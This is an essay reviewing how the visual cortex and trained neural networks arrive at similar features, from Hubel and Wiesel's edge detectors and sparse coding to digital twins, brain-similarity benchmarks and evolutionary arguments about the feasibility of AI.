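Barn owls and cats are only distantly related, yet both have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. This may be because both see natural scenes, which can be described compactly by their edges. Evolution, learning and computer programs could therefore all arrive at edge detectors independently.

### Simple and complex cells

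Hubel and Wiesel described these neurons in cats in 1959, after mapping how single V1 neurons responded to light in different parts of the visual scene. Some of them, which they called simple cells, have receptive fields made of long strips side by side. Light in one strip makes the neuron fire more, and light in the next makes it fire less. Hubel and Wiesel's definition of a simple cell, quoted in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), also requires that a map of the strips predict how the neuron responds to other shapes.

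Such a map amounts to a table of weights. If I(x, y) is the brightness at a point, measured from the average, and w(x, y) is the neuron's weight there, the basic model of a simple cell's response is

r = max(0, Σ w(x, y) I(x, y)).

The sum is largest when the bright side of an edge covers a strip with positive weights and the dark side covers a strip with negative ones. Turning or shifting the edge puts some of the light on the negative strip and weakens the response. The direction, place and width of the strips therefore determine which edges the neuron responds to most strongly.

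Complex cells also prefer a particular angle, but they respond to light and dark bars alike, wherever the bars fall in the receptive field. The standard model uses two simple filters, with the strips of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. It squares their outputs and adds them. As a striped pattern slides past, the two outputs vary as cos p and sin p, where p is the position of the stripes. Since cos²p + sin²p = 1, the total stays the same.

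### Describing a picture cheaply

These models describe what the cells do without explaining why a brain should have them. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), proposed that V1 describes each image with a few features chosen from a large set. This is a sparse code. They wrote a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of features,

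I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y),

where φᵢ is the i-th feature, itself a small picture, and the weight aᵢ is the amount of it in the patch. The features are the same for every patch, but the weights change. The algorithm searches for features and weights that minimise the cost

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes nonzero weights. S grows with the size of a weight, as |x| and log(1 + x²) do, σ sets the scale for measuring weights, and λ sets the importance of the penalty relative to accuracy.

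The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the features fixed and finds the best weights for a patch. Each weight changes at the rate

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until all of them settle (λ here absorbs a factor of one half). The number bᵢ = Σ φᵢ I measures how well feature i matches the patch. Cᵢⱼ = Σ φᵢ φⱼ measures how much features i and j overlap, so the second term lowers a weight when other features already account for the same part of the patch. S′ is the slope of S, and the last term pulls every weight towards zero.

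In the second step, the algorithm keeps the weights and adjusts the features:

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩.

Here Î is the reconstructed patch, η is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the angle brackets mean an average over many patches. If the reconstruction is too dark at some point, features with positive weights become slightly brighter there. The algorithm also rescales the features during learning. Otherwise they could grow without limit, and the penalty on the weights would fall simply because the weights shrank to compensate.

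A patch of four pixels illustrates the penalty on weights. Suppose the two left pixels have brightness −1 and the two right pixels +1, S is the absolute value, σ is 1 and λ is 0.1. If each feature represents a single pixel, an exact description needs four weights of size 1, and the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An edge feature with −0.5 in the left pixels and +0.5 in the right ones has the same overall strength as a pixel feature, since the squares of its values also add up to 1. A single weight of 2 on this feature reproduces the patch with a penalty of only 0.2. The first step would lower this weight slightly, to 1.95, because this reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 in squared error.

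Pixel features do better if the patch has one pixel of brightness 2 and three of brightness 0. Describing this patch takes one pixel feature, with a penalty of 0.2. Describing it with an even grey, a vertical edge, a horizontal edge and a checkerboard, all built from values of ±0.5, takes four weights of size 1, with a total penalty of 0.4. The features with the lowest penalty therefore depend on the images. Olshausen and Field confirmed this with artificial pictures. The algorithm learned single pixels from pictures made of scattered bright pixels, and stripes from pictures made of a few striped patterns.

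### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field then cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They started with 192 random features. After about 400,000 patches, the features had stopped changing, and nearly all consisted of light and dark strips at a particular angle within a small area. Together they covered all positions and angles, and a range of widths.

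The learned features matched simple cells closely but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. They responded to stripe widths spanning about 1.1 octaves (doublings), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

Principal components analysis, an older method, fails on the same kind of images. It looks for patterns with uncorrelated weights that capture as much of the variation as possible, and the patterns it finds are waves that spread across the whole patch. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain that correlations between pairs of pixels show how strongly each wave is present in an image but not how the waves line up. An edge is a place where waves of many different widths line up, so a method that uses only pairwise correlations cannot find it.

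Bell and Sejnowski used independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that one output gives no information about the others. They trained it on 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the 144 resulting filters were again small edge detectors. They were mostly finer than Olshausen and Field's features, partly because the two teams had preprocessed their photographs differently. The outputs were also sparse, usually near zero and occasionally large, so for natural images, looking for independent outputs produces much the same filters as looking for sparse ones.

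Neurons use energy when they fire, and estimates of the energy available to the primate cortex imply that its neurons can average only about one spike per second. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) cites edge detectors in people, mice and computer models as a classic case of a shared solution to describing natural images with limited energy. The paper argues that systems come to resemble each other where they face the same constraints, and that they need not all converge on one best description of the world. A bee with a larger brain and more experience, for example, would still not see the world as a person does.

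At least for edge detectors, this supports one premise of the argument from convergence, that what arises repeatedly is easy to find. A program that started from random features learned edge detectors from ten photographs, though only because natural images contain many edges.

### Many rules lead to edges

The algorithm's success does not show that V1 uses it. Olshausen and Field tried three different penalties and got similar features from all of them. Bell and Sejnowski list several other methods that produce features with a preferred angle, including a modified form of Hebbian learning and a method that makes each output hard to predict from the others. The shapes of the receptive fields alone are therefore not enough to identify which of these rules produced them.

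It is also unclear whether neurons could carry out the calculations. Bell and Sejnowski concede that their rule may be biologically implausible, because each connection needs information from other output neurons. Olshausen and Field say that theirs can work with local signals, but later modellers have doubted this. Animals also don't need to see natural scenes to develop edge detectors, since ferrets raised in the dark form nearly normal orientation maps. Evolution may have produced growth rules that create economical features before the eyes open, and experience may then refine them.

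Another objection, made in *V1 and information coding*, is that the retina already removes much of the repetition in images, and that V1 has too many neurons for its main purpose to be encoding them more efficiently. By one estimate, about 100,000 neurons in a macaque's V1 receive signals from a patch of retina equivalent to only 14 by 14 pixels. A sparse code can have more features than pixels, a case that Olshausen and Field examined in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Extra neurons can therefore make a code sparser, but they may also prepare the image for later stages of processing.

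### How much of V1 remained unexplained

In 2005 Olshausen and Field themselves estimated that as much as 85 percent of what V1 does was still unexplained. They thought experimenters might have missed 60 percent of its neurons, because electrodes tend to pick up the ones that fire often. Models explained only 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the studied neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying 40 percent of the neurons by somewhat under 40 percent of their responses gives an explained share of about 15 percent.

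This is a rough figure, and it assumes that nothing known about the recorded neurons applies to the others. But Olshausen, in the review by Carandini and colleagues, gave further reasons for doubt. Experimenters had mostly used spots and stripes, which may not reveal how a neuron responds to a natural scene such as a forest. Theorists had concentrated on the results they could explain. Inputs from outside the thalamus, including other V1 neurons, seemed to account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a layer 4 neuron's response, so no model of a single neuron could fully predict its response.

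Some of Olshausen's co-authors were more optimistic. For one simple cell in a ferret, a plain weighted sum predicted the responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73, though this was the study's best-predicted cell. Later work supported much of Olshausen's caution. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, still described the best predictions as quite poor. In the same year, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* noted that many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells.

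### Digital twins

Researchers now get much better predictions from digital twins, which are artificial networks trained directly on brain recordings. Ding and colleagues used one with the MICrONS data.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained the shared part of their twin on about 66,000 neurons from V1 and other visual areas in eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of film. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the randomness of neurons. For the MICrONS mouse, which was not one of the eight, the median score ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recordings. Squaring these scores shows that the twin predicted roughly 34 to 58 percent of the variation that any model could predict. A twin trained only on natural films also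 predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of its training films.

Digital twins also work for monkeys. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that a model of macaque V1 met the required correlation for 438 neurons, 84 percent of those recorded, though the threshold was a lenient 0.4.

A twin can predict well without computing the way the brain does. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), Lima, Beyeler and colleagues trained eight twins of different designs on the same recordings from mouse V1. Two predicted almost equally well, scoring 0.527 and 0.533. But when the researchers used the two twins' internal activity to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had, they were right 78 percent of the time with one and 61 percent with the other. Across the eight, twins that predicted better did tend to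 carry more information about angles, so the scores are informative, but they are not enough to determine what V1 computes.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison with the simple models in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*. They started with a large network and removed parts for as long as it still predicted the neurons' responses well. They used new recordings from 29,608 neurons in six mice, each of which saw more than 30,000 images, and existing recordings from 166 monkey neurons. The table gives the percentage of predictable variation that each model explained.

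| Model | Mouse V1 | Monkey V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and complex edge filters | 21 | – |
| Weighted sum with a fixed output curve | 31 | – |
| Two-layer network | 71 | 56 |
| Four-layer network | 73 | 56 |

The mouse figures cover only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to the images. If we count the others as unexplained, as the 2005 estimate did with missed neurons, the 73 percent figure falls to about 36 percent. That is still more than twice the earlier 15 percent, although the two estimates come from different animals and kinds of image.

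Two layers were nearly as good as four, and the first layer needed only 16 filters, which resembled edge detectors and spots. The second layer combined these into 320 patterns that were more complicated. Du and colleagues conclude that V1 builds a very large set of features from a small set of filters. Having so many features may be useful for recognising textures, because similar networks that they trained to do this needed more than 200 filters in the second layer but only 16 in the first. Other work with twins has also found neurons that do more than detect edges. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes mouse neurons that need a particular pattern in one part of the receptive field but accept a range of patterns in the other.

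Du and colleagues then gave each neuron a small model. The models shared a first layer and lost no accuracy. They needed an average of 32 second-layer filters for a mouse neuron and only 7 for a monkey neuron. The 16 shared filters, each 25 by 25 pixels, contain 10,000 numbers. Judging by the sizes of the other parts, each mouse neuron needs another two or three thousand numbers, and each monkey neuron about a thousand. The edge-filter model in the first row of the table needs only nine per neuron: two for its position, five for the shape of the filter, and two for the mix of simple and complex responses. In mice, the small models use hundreds of times as many numbers per neuron as the edge-filter model and explain a little over three times as much.

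At that rate, a description of all 14,504 mouse neurons would take tens of millions of numbers, whereas Olshausen and Field's cost function fits on one line. But a twin describes what particular neurons do, while the cost function is a proposed explanation of why they came to do it. Even the 192 features that their algorithm learned contain 49,152 numbers. Those features account for the basic shapes of simple cells' receptive fields. In 1996 Olshausen and Field had still to explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of movement and why complex cells behave as they do.

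## Comparing trained networks with the visual cortex

Researchers can test whether brains and machines reach the same solutions independently by comparing activity in the visual cortex with activity inside networks trained to recognise objects. These networks learn from pictures and never receive data from a brain. A digital twin learns from recordings of the neurons it describes, so its accuracy is no evidence of independent solutions. The comparison with trained networks also extends beyond V1 to later visual areas, about which sparse coding explains little.

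### Measuring brain similarity

Experimenters show the same pictures to an animal and to a network and record the responses of both. A network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers usually build a stand-in for each neuron out of a weighted mixture of units. If xⱼ is the activity of unit j, the predicted response is ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. The researchers choose the weights wⱼ that minimise

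Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where y is the neuron's actual response, the first sum covers all the pictures, and λ sets how strongly the second term favours small weights. A network with more units than there are pictures could otherwise match any neuron on those pictures, even one that fired at random. To guard against this, researchers calculate the score on new pictures that played no part in choosing the weights.

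The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron that fires ten times at a picture may fire fourteen times when the same picture is shown again. The highest score possible given this randomness is called the noise ceiling. If 60 percent of the variation in a neuron's responses repeats from one showing to the next, a model that explains 30 percent of the variation has explained half of what any model could. Some studies report this corrected figure and others report the raw one, so their scores are often not comparable.

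Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), needs no fitted weights. Researchers draw up a table of how similarly the network responds to each pair of pictures, and a second table for the brain. They adjust each table so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two tables, then

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two adjusted tables. CKA is 1 when the adjusted tables are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated, provided there are enough pictures. A network and a brain area will tend to have a high CKA if both respond similarly to two dogs and differently to a dog and a truck, whichever units or neurons produce those responses.

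### The founding result

In monkeys and people, object recognition depends on a series of areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, made while two macaques looked at 5,760 pictures. The pictures showed objects such as cars, faces and chairs in many positions, sizes and poses, against unrelated backgrounds.

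The researchers first tested thousands of small convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters at every position in a picture. Among about 2,000 networks with randomly chosen designs, those that sorted the objects into eight categories more accurately also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.78 among another 2,000 networks, produced by a search that selected designs for sorting well. The best of these predicted IT as well as the best networks from a search that selected directly for predicting IT.

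The team then built a larger, four-layer network, using entirely different objects to develop it. The network matched human performance on the recognition tests. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below best matched V4, explaining 51.7 percent.

The match did not come from category information alone, because a hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the task and the layered design together produced the resemblance. They had considered only networks that seemed biologically plausible, so they could not test the effect of the task without the layered design.

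Yamins later generalised the method in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems*. He describes a brain system by a class of architectures, a goal and a learning rule, and expects the real system to come close to the best solution that the rule can reach. This would be a short description for someone building the system, who wouldn't have to list the weights that training produces. Yamins also reports that convolutional networks that recognise speech and music better also predict the human auditory cortex better, with a correlation of 0.87. One class of network therefore suits both vision and hearing, which fits the evidence from rewired ferrets that sensory areas share principles.

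### Six hundred networks

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, call the resemblance a form of convergent evolution. They compared 630 existing networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. The 594 vision networks received the photographs, while the 36 language models received only a human-written caption for each photograph.

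Among the vision networks, accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.53 with the CKA score. Among the language models, a combined score on tests of reasoning, knowledge and language had a correlation of 0.89 with CKA. These correlations measure how consistently brain similarity rises with performance, not how closely any network matches a brain. Squaring them shows that performance accounts for about 28 percent of the variance in brain similarity among the vision networks and 79 percent among the language models.

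The stronger relationship appeared in language models, which is odd because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. The language models best matched regions linked to memory, emotion and abstract meaning. Shen and colleagues suggest that language requires more abstract processing, which leaves fewer good solutions. But the two correlations come from different networks and different tests. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation more likely.

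The team also followed a few networks through training. The vision networks reached about 85 percent of their maximum similarity after a fifth of their training, while accuracy climbed more gradually. In the language models, similarity levelled off after about a tenth of the training text, when test scores had risen only about halfway. The researchers infer that brain-like activity may be a necessary step towards good performance.

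The order of events cannot establish that. Basic features such as edge detectors may form early and raise the similarity score, while accuracy depends on later refinements that barely affect the score. In the middle layers of the language models, similarity even fell somewhat after its early rise, while performance was still improving.

When the researchers grouped the networks by which brain regions each layer matched, the groups reflected architecture more than anything else, and language models were mostly separate from vision networks. These differences suggest that if all the networks were approaching one solution, they were still far from it.

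### Training on cells and satellite images

Existing networks differ in size, design and training data all at once, so it is hard to tell what causes their resemblance to the brain. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) therefore trained eight versions of one network, DINOv3, from scratch. DINOv3 is a transformer, a design in which any part of an image can influence how the network processes any other part. It learns from images that nobody has labelled or sorted into categories.

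They used the linear fit and scans of eight people from the collection that Shen's team had used. The main version's average correlation with the brain rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, so a third of the final average was present in a network with random weights and came from the architecture and the pictures alone. These averages are taken over many voxels and are not corrected for noise. At the best voxel the correlation was 0.45, which accounts for about 20 percent of the variation. The score was halfway to its final value after 2 percent of the training, or about 800 million images.

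Model size made less difference. In a comparison of four versions, the score rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. However, the main version, with 7 billion, does not fit this trend.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter version on 10 million images each. One copy received ordinary photographs, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the copy trained on photographs ended with the highest score and led in most of the regions studied, including V1.

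The improvement in that copy probably comes from regularities that all three kinds of image share, such as edges and textures. It cannot come from practice with the scenes people normally see, because human vision did not evolve to interpret stained cells. The remaining gap shows that the choice of images matters too, even for the earliest visual area.

Raugel and colleagues also found that the network's early layers best matched areas near V1 and the brain's first responses to a picture, while later layers matched more distant areas and slower responses. The match with prefrontal areas developed last. Among the regions studied, those that the network took longer to match also tend to grow more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88.

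This striking parallel may have an ordinary explanation. DINOv3 is designed to build complex features out of simple ones, and in any such system the simple features are likely to settle first. The match with prefrontal areas does not extend to planning, because the participants only looked at pictures and judged whether they had seen them before.

### Better recognition and falling similarity

Using three benchmarks, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that as networks improved at object recognition, they stopped becoming more like the visual cortex. If the visual cortex were the best solution to object recognition, the resemblance should have kept increasing.

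The first was Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well a linear fit to their activity predicts the responses of neurons in monkey IT. For years the best scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best scores have declined.

The second benchmark used recordings from IT neurons in monkeys that fixated different points in natural pictures. These recordings show how strongly the neurons respond to each part of a picture. The team tested hundreds of networks from a standard library and measured their accuracy on a version of ImageNet that had also been given to people. 111 networks (30 percent) performed at human level, and four did better. Again, similarity to IT first rose with accuracy and then fell. One of the four superhuman networks,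 released in 2023, was no closer to IT than a small 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

The third benchmark compared the features that people and networks rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers mapped the pixels that most affected each network's decision and measured how well these maps agreed with the players' maps. The network that matched people best captured about half the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks. Some of these more accurate networks used background textures or watermarks to identify objects.

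The decline can be avoided. Similarity to IT improved significantly when the team trained networks to classify pictures while also relying on the features that people had marked. But this method gives the network human data, so the resulting resemblance is no longer independent of that data.

These findings partly conflict with those of Shen's team, who report that similarity to the brain keeps rising, though more slowly, as accuracy nears its maximum. Similarity can rise with accuracy across networks as a whole and still fall among the most accurate, since most networks are less accurate than those. The studies also used different species and measures, and Linsley's team focused on the highest similarity achieved at each level of accuracy. None of this fully explains the disagreement. The monkey recordings measure neurons' activity more directly, since each voxel averages over many neurons.

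Engineers reached human-level accuracy on ImageNet with networks that rely on partly different features from ours. There is evidently more than one way to do well on this test, which makes it easier to build a visual system that succeeds. However, the argument that vision is easy to find relied on repeated arrival at the same solution, and that evidence is weaker for the most accurate networks because they are less similar to the visual cortex.

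### One picture of reality or many

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim about convergence. It reports that as vision networks and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. A photograph and its caption have different formats but a common cause in the world. The paper proposes that capable systems are converging on a shared statistical model of that world, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. It mentions brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the implication for brains explicit by treating brain activity as a third view of the same reality, alongside images and text. If the hypothesis is right and brains share this model, larger and more capable networks should resemble brains more.

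*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Common similarity scores rise as networks become wider or deeper, even when the networks have nothing more in common. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the data so that items no longer matched across the two networks, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend with size then largely disappeared for CKA and two other measures of overall structure, but survived for measures of whether two networks give each item the same nearest neighbours. For example, networks increasingly agree that a photograph of a spaniel belongs next to one of a terrier, but not on how far apart the two should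 be.

This correction may also affect the correlation of 0.89. Shen's team measured brain similarity with CKA, and larger language models usually perform better, so model size could explain some of the correlation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between networks is not enough to show that they have recovered the structure of reality. Larger networks also have more room for accidental correlations. A theory of representation needs another test, perhaps based on what a system can do.

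The main rival to the Platonic view is Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, which attributes resemblance between systems to shared constraints. An Umwelt is the part of the world that matters to a particular organism, given its senses, body and goals. A system that differs from the rest may be suited to a different Umwelt, whereas on the Platonic view such differences are mostly errors that more data and capacity would remove.

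The two hypotheses therefore disagree most clearly about differences. Bosch and colleagues point out that many differences are systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor and people have three, and networks trained on photographs tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. This is good evidence against the idea that every difference is noise, but weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns what happens as data and capacity increase towards a limit that no existing system has reached. Any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so the Umwelt hypothesis can explain almost any result unless its defenders specify beforehand which constraints matter.

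A fair test would train networks with unusual senses, tasks and data and see whether they still came to resemble the human brain. The experiment with satellite and cell images was a small test of this kind. The networks became more similar to the brain whichever images they were trained on, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but the increase was larger with familiar images, which supports the Umwelt hypothesis.

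### Features that recur across networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what vision networks have in common. They gave 162 networks 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated how similar its responses to the two pictures in every possible pair were, and then reduced this table of similarities to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a score of zero or more. One dimension might give high scores to animals, and another to pictures with a certain texture.

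The team then looked for the closest match to each dimension in every other network. After a correction for chance, a dimension that recurred perfectly in all the networks would score 1, but actual scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even when the researchers repeated the reduction to 50 dimensions on a single network, from different random starting points, the results typically agreed only to about 0.84. The most widely shared dimensions therefore scored about two thirds of the practical maximum.

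Volunteers recruited online looked at the highest-scoring pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 percent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 percent grouped pictures wholly or partly by the type of object or its meaning. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the shared dimensions come from learning.

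The more widely shared a network's dimensions were, the better they predicted both activity in macaque IT and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The correlations across networks were 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted only 42 percent of people's choices and the other half only 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

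These results support some convergence but contradict part of the Platonic account. A network's size and its accuracy on ImageNet were almost uncorrelated with how widely its dimensions recurred (0.08 and −0.04, respectively). If better networks were converging on a single model of reality, both correlations should have been clearly positive. Dimensions found in only one network also contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the shared dimensions did. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence far from complete.

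### How independent the networks are

Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes independently, but engineers knew about the visual cortex when they designed convolutional networks. Yamins calls these networks a broad generalisation of Hubel and Wiesel's ideas. The networks' small receptive fields and successive stages come from neuroscience, which partly explains why they resemble the cortex in those respects.

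Some of the resemblance comes from training rather than design. In Raugel's experiment, training tripled the score of a network whose architecture stayed the same. Convolutional networks also develop edge detectors in their first layers without engineers specifying them. Transformers borrow less from the visual cortex than convolutional networks do, yet Shen and colleagues found them slightly more brain-like at the same accuracy. But transformers still use the most important borrowed idea, processing a picture in a long series of stages, so this comparison does not test its effect.

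People also shape the training data. As Bosch and colleagues note, people photograph places where people live and choose subjects that interest them. People also choose the categories that networks learn, such as the dog breeds in ImageNet. The language models in Shen's study processed captions in which people described what they saw in the pictures. Much of these models' resemblance to a human brain may come from the human perception already reflected in the captions.

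Networks that learn without labels reduce the problem, since their training doesn't specify which pictures belong together. Mahner and colleagues found no reliable sign that architecture or the amount of training data determined how widely a network's dimensions were shared, but the task could matter a great deal. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes developed the most widely shared dimensions, far more than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture. A network trained only on faces also scored low. Much of what the networks share therefore seems to depend on training them to do what people do with pictures.

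The linear fit is a further difficulty. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that networks of very different designs predicted this region equally well after training and fitting. The designs may all have converged on the brain's solution, or the fit may have been flexible enough to hide their differences.

Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 units behave exactly like the neurons in some brain area, and the other 900 do something unrelated. A fit that predicts the neurons from the units can score perfectly by giving those 900 a weight of zero. Predicting the units from the neurons would reveal the difference, because the fit would fail on the 900.

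Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, ran such fits in both directions. They compared the results with how well one animal's brain predicts another's, since a good model should match a brain about as well as another brain of the same species does. In human brain scans, the candidate networks predicted brain responses almost equally well, but they differed clearly in how well brain responses predicted them. The most brain-like networks had also been trained to make neighbouring units respond alike, as neurons do in an orientation map. Training on a task alone had therefore missed something about the brain that this extra constraint from biology added.

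The match between the order of a network's layers and the order of brain areas is also weaker evidence than it looks. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained two networks directly on scans of V1 to V4. The network that predicted all four areas jointly learned a hierarchy, but the one with a separate branch for each area did not. A network can evidently predict activity in those areas without copying their sequence, so the accuracy of a layered network does not prove that the brain computes in the same steps.

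The networks are not independent of one another either. Engineers copy designs that work, train them on a few popular image datasets, and nearly always use backpropagation. Testing another hundred networks of this kind would therefore add little independent evidence, just as testing another hundred rodents would add little to the study of orientation maps.

### The convergence that remains

These objections do not explain all of the resemblance. Networks that start with random weights and receive no brain data still learn edge detectors and group pictures by the kind of object they show. The primate visual cortex has edge detectors and groups images this way too. Training a network on microscope images of cells can also make it more brain-like, so at least part of the resemblance does not depend on the kinds of photographs people usually take.

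Brains and networks that process similar images for similar purposes learn some of the same features, much as another creature crossing Simon's beach would leave a track like the ant's. These features reflect regularities in the world, so a designer does not have to specify them.

The resemblance between trained networks and the visual cortex is weak evidence about how the brain learns, since many learning rules produce edge detectors and the brain's own could still be a patchwork of special mechanisms. The networks' designers also already knew about the visual cortex's sequence of stages and used it as a starting point. Their success shows that engineers can build a visual system when they have an example to follow, which is easier than evolving one without an example.

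## What evolutionary history says about the difficulty of intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning ahead or having an example to copy. Since the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec has argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce it too. He compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too before long.

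*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution found a working design by blind search, so such designs cannot be too rare, and engineers will probably find one by some method of their own. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could rerun natural selection on fast computers, copying the most capable programs with small changes until human-level intelligence appears.

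The argument from problem difficulty assumes that if evolution did something without extraordinary luck, engineers can do it too. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as harder for evolution than for people. But evolution built bodies that grow from a single cell and heal themselves, and engineers have built no machine that does this. Shulman and Bostrom accept that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the argument. They add that someone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument from evolution.

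### Rerunning evolution on computers

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computing power a rerun of evolution would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer would have to run up to a billion times faster than nature to repeat their evolution in one year. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and about 10¹⁰ with a very detailed one.

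Their estimate is between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. The upper figure is the product 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰. The lower figure is harder to reproduce, because the least computationally demanding models they mention need about one operation per second for each neuron, which gives 10³⁴, a thousand times the published 10³¹.

The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Computing power has since grown faster than they assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total was about 1.5 × 10²². Even if that total tripled during 2026, as Epoch AI estimates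 it did in 2025, it would still be about 200 million times smaller than 10³¹.

Buying more chips of the same kind would not be enough to reach 10³¹ operations per second. Epoch AI describes a data centre with the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At that efficiency, this would take about 90 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

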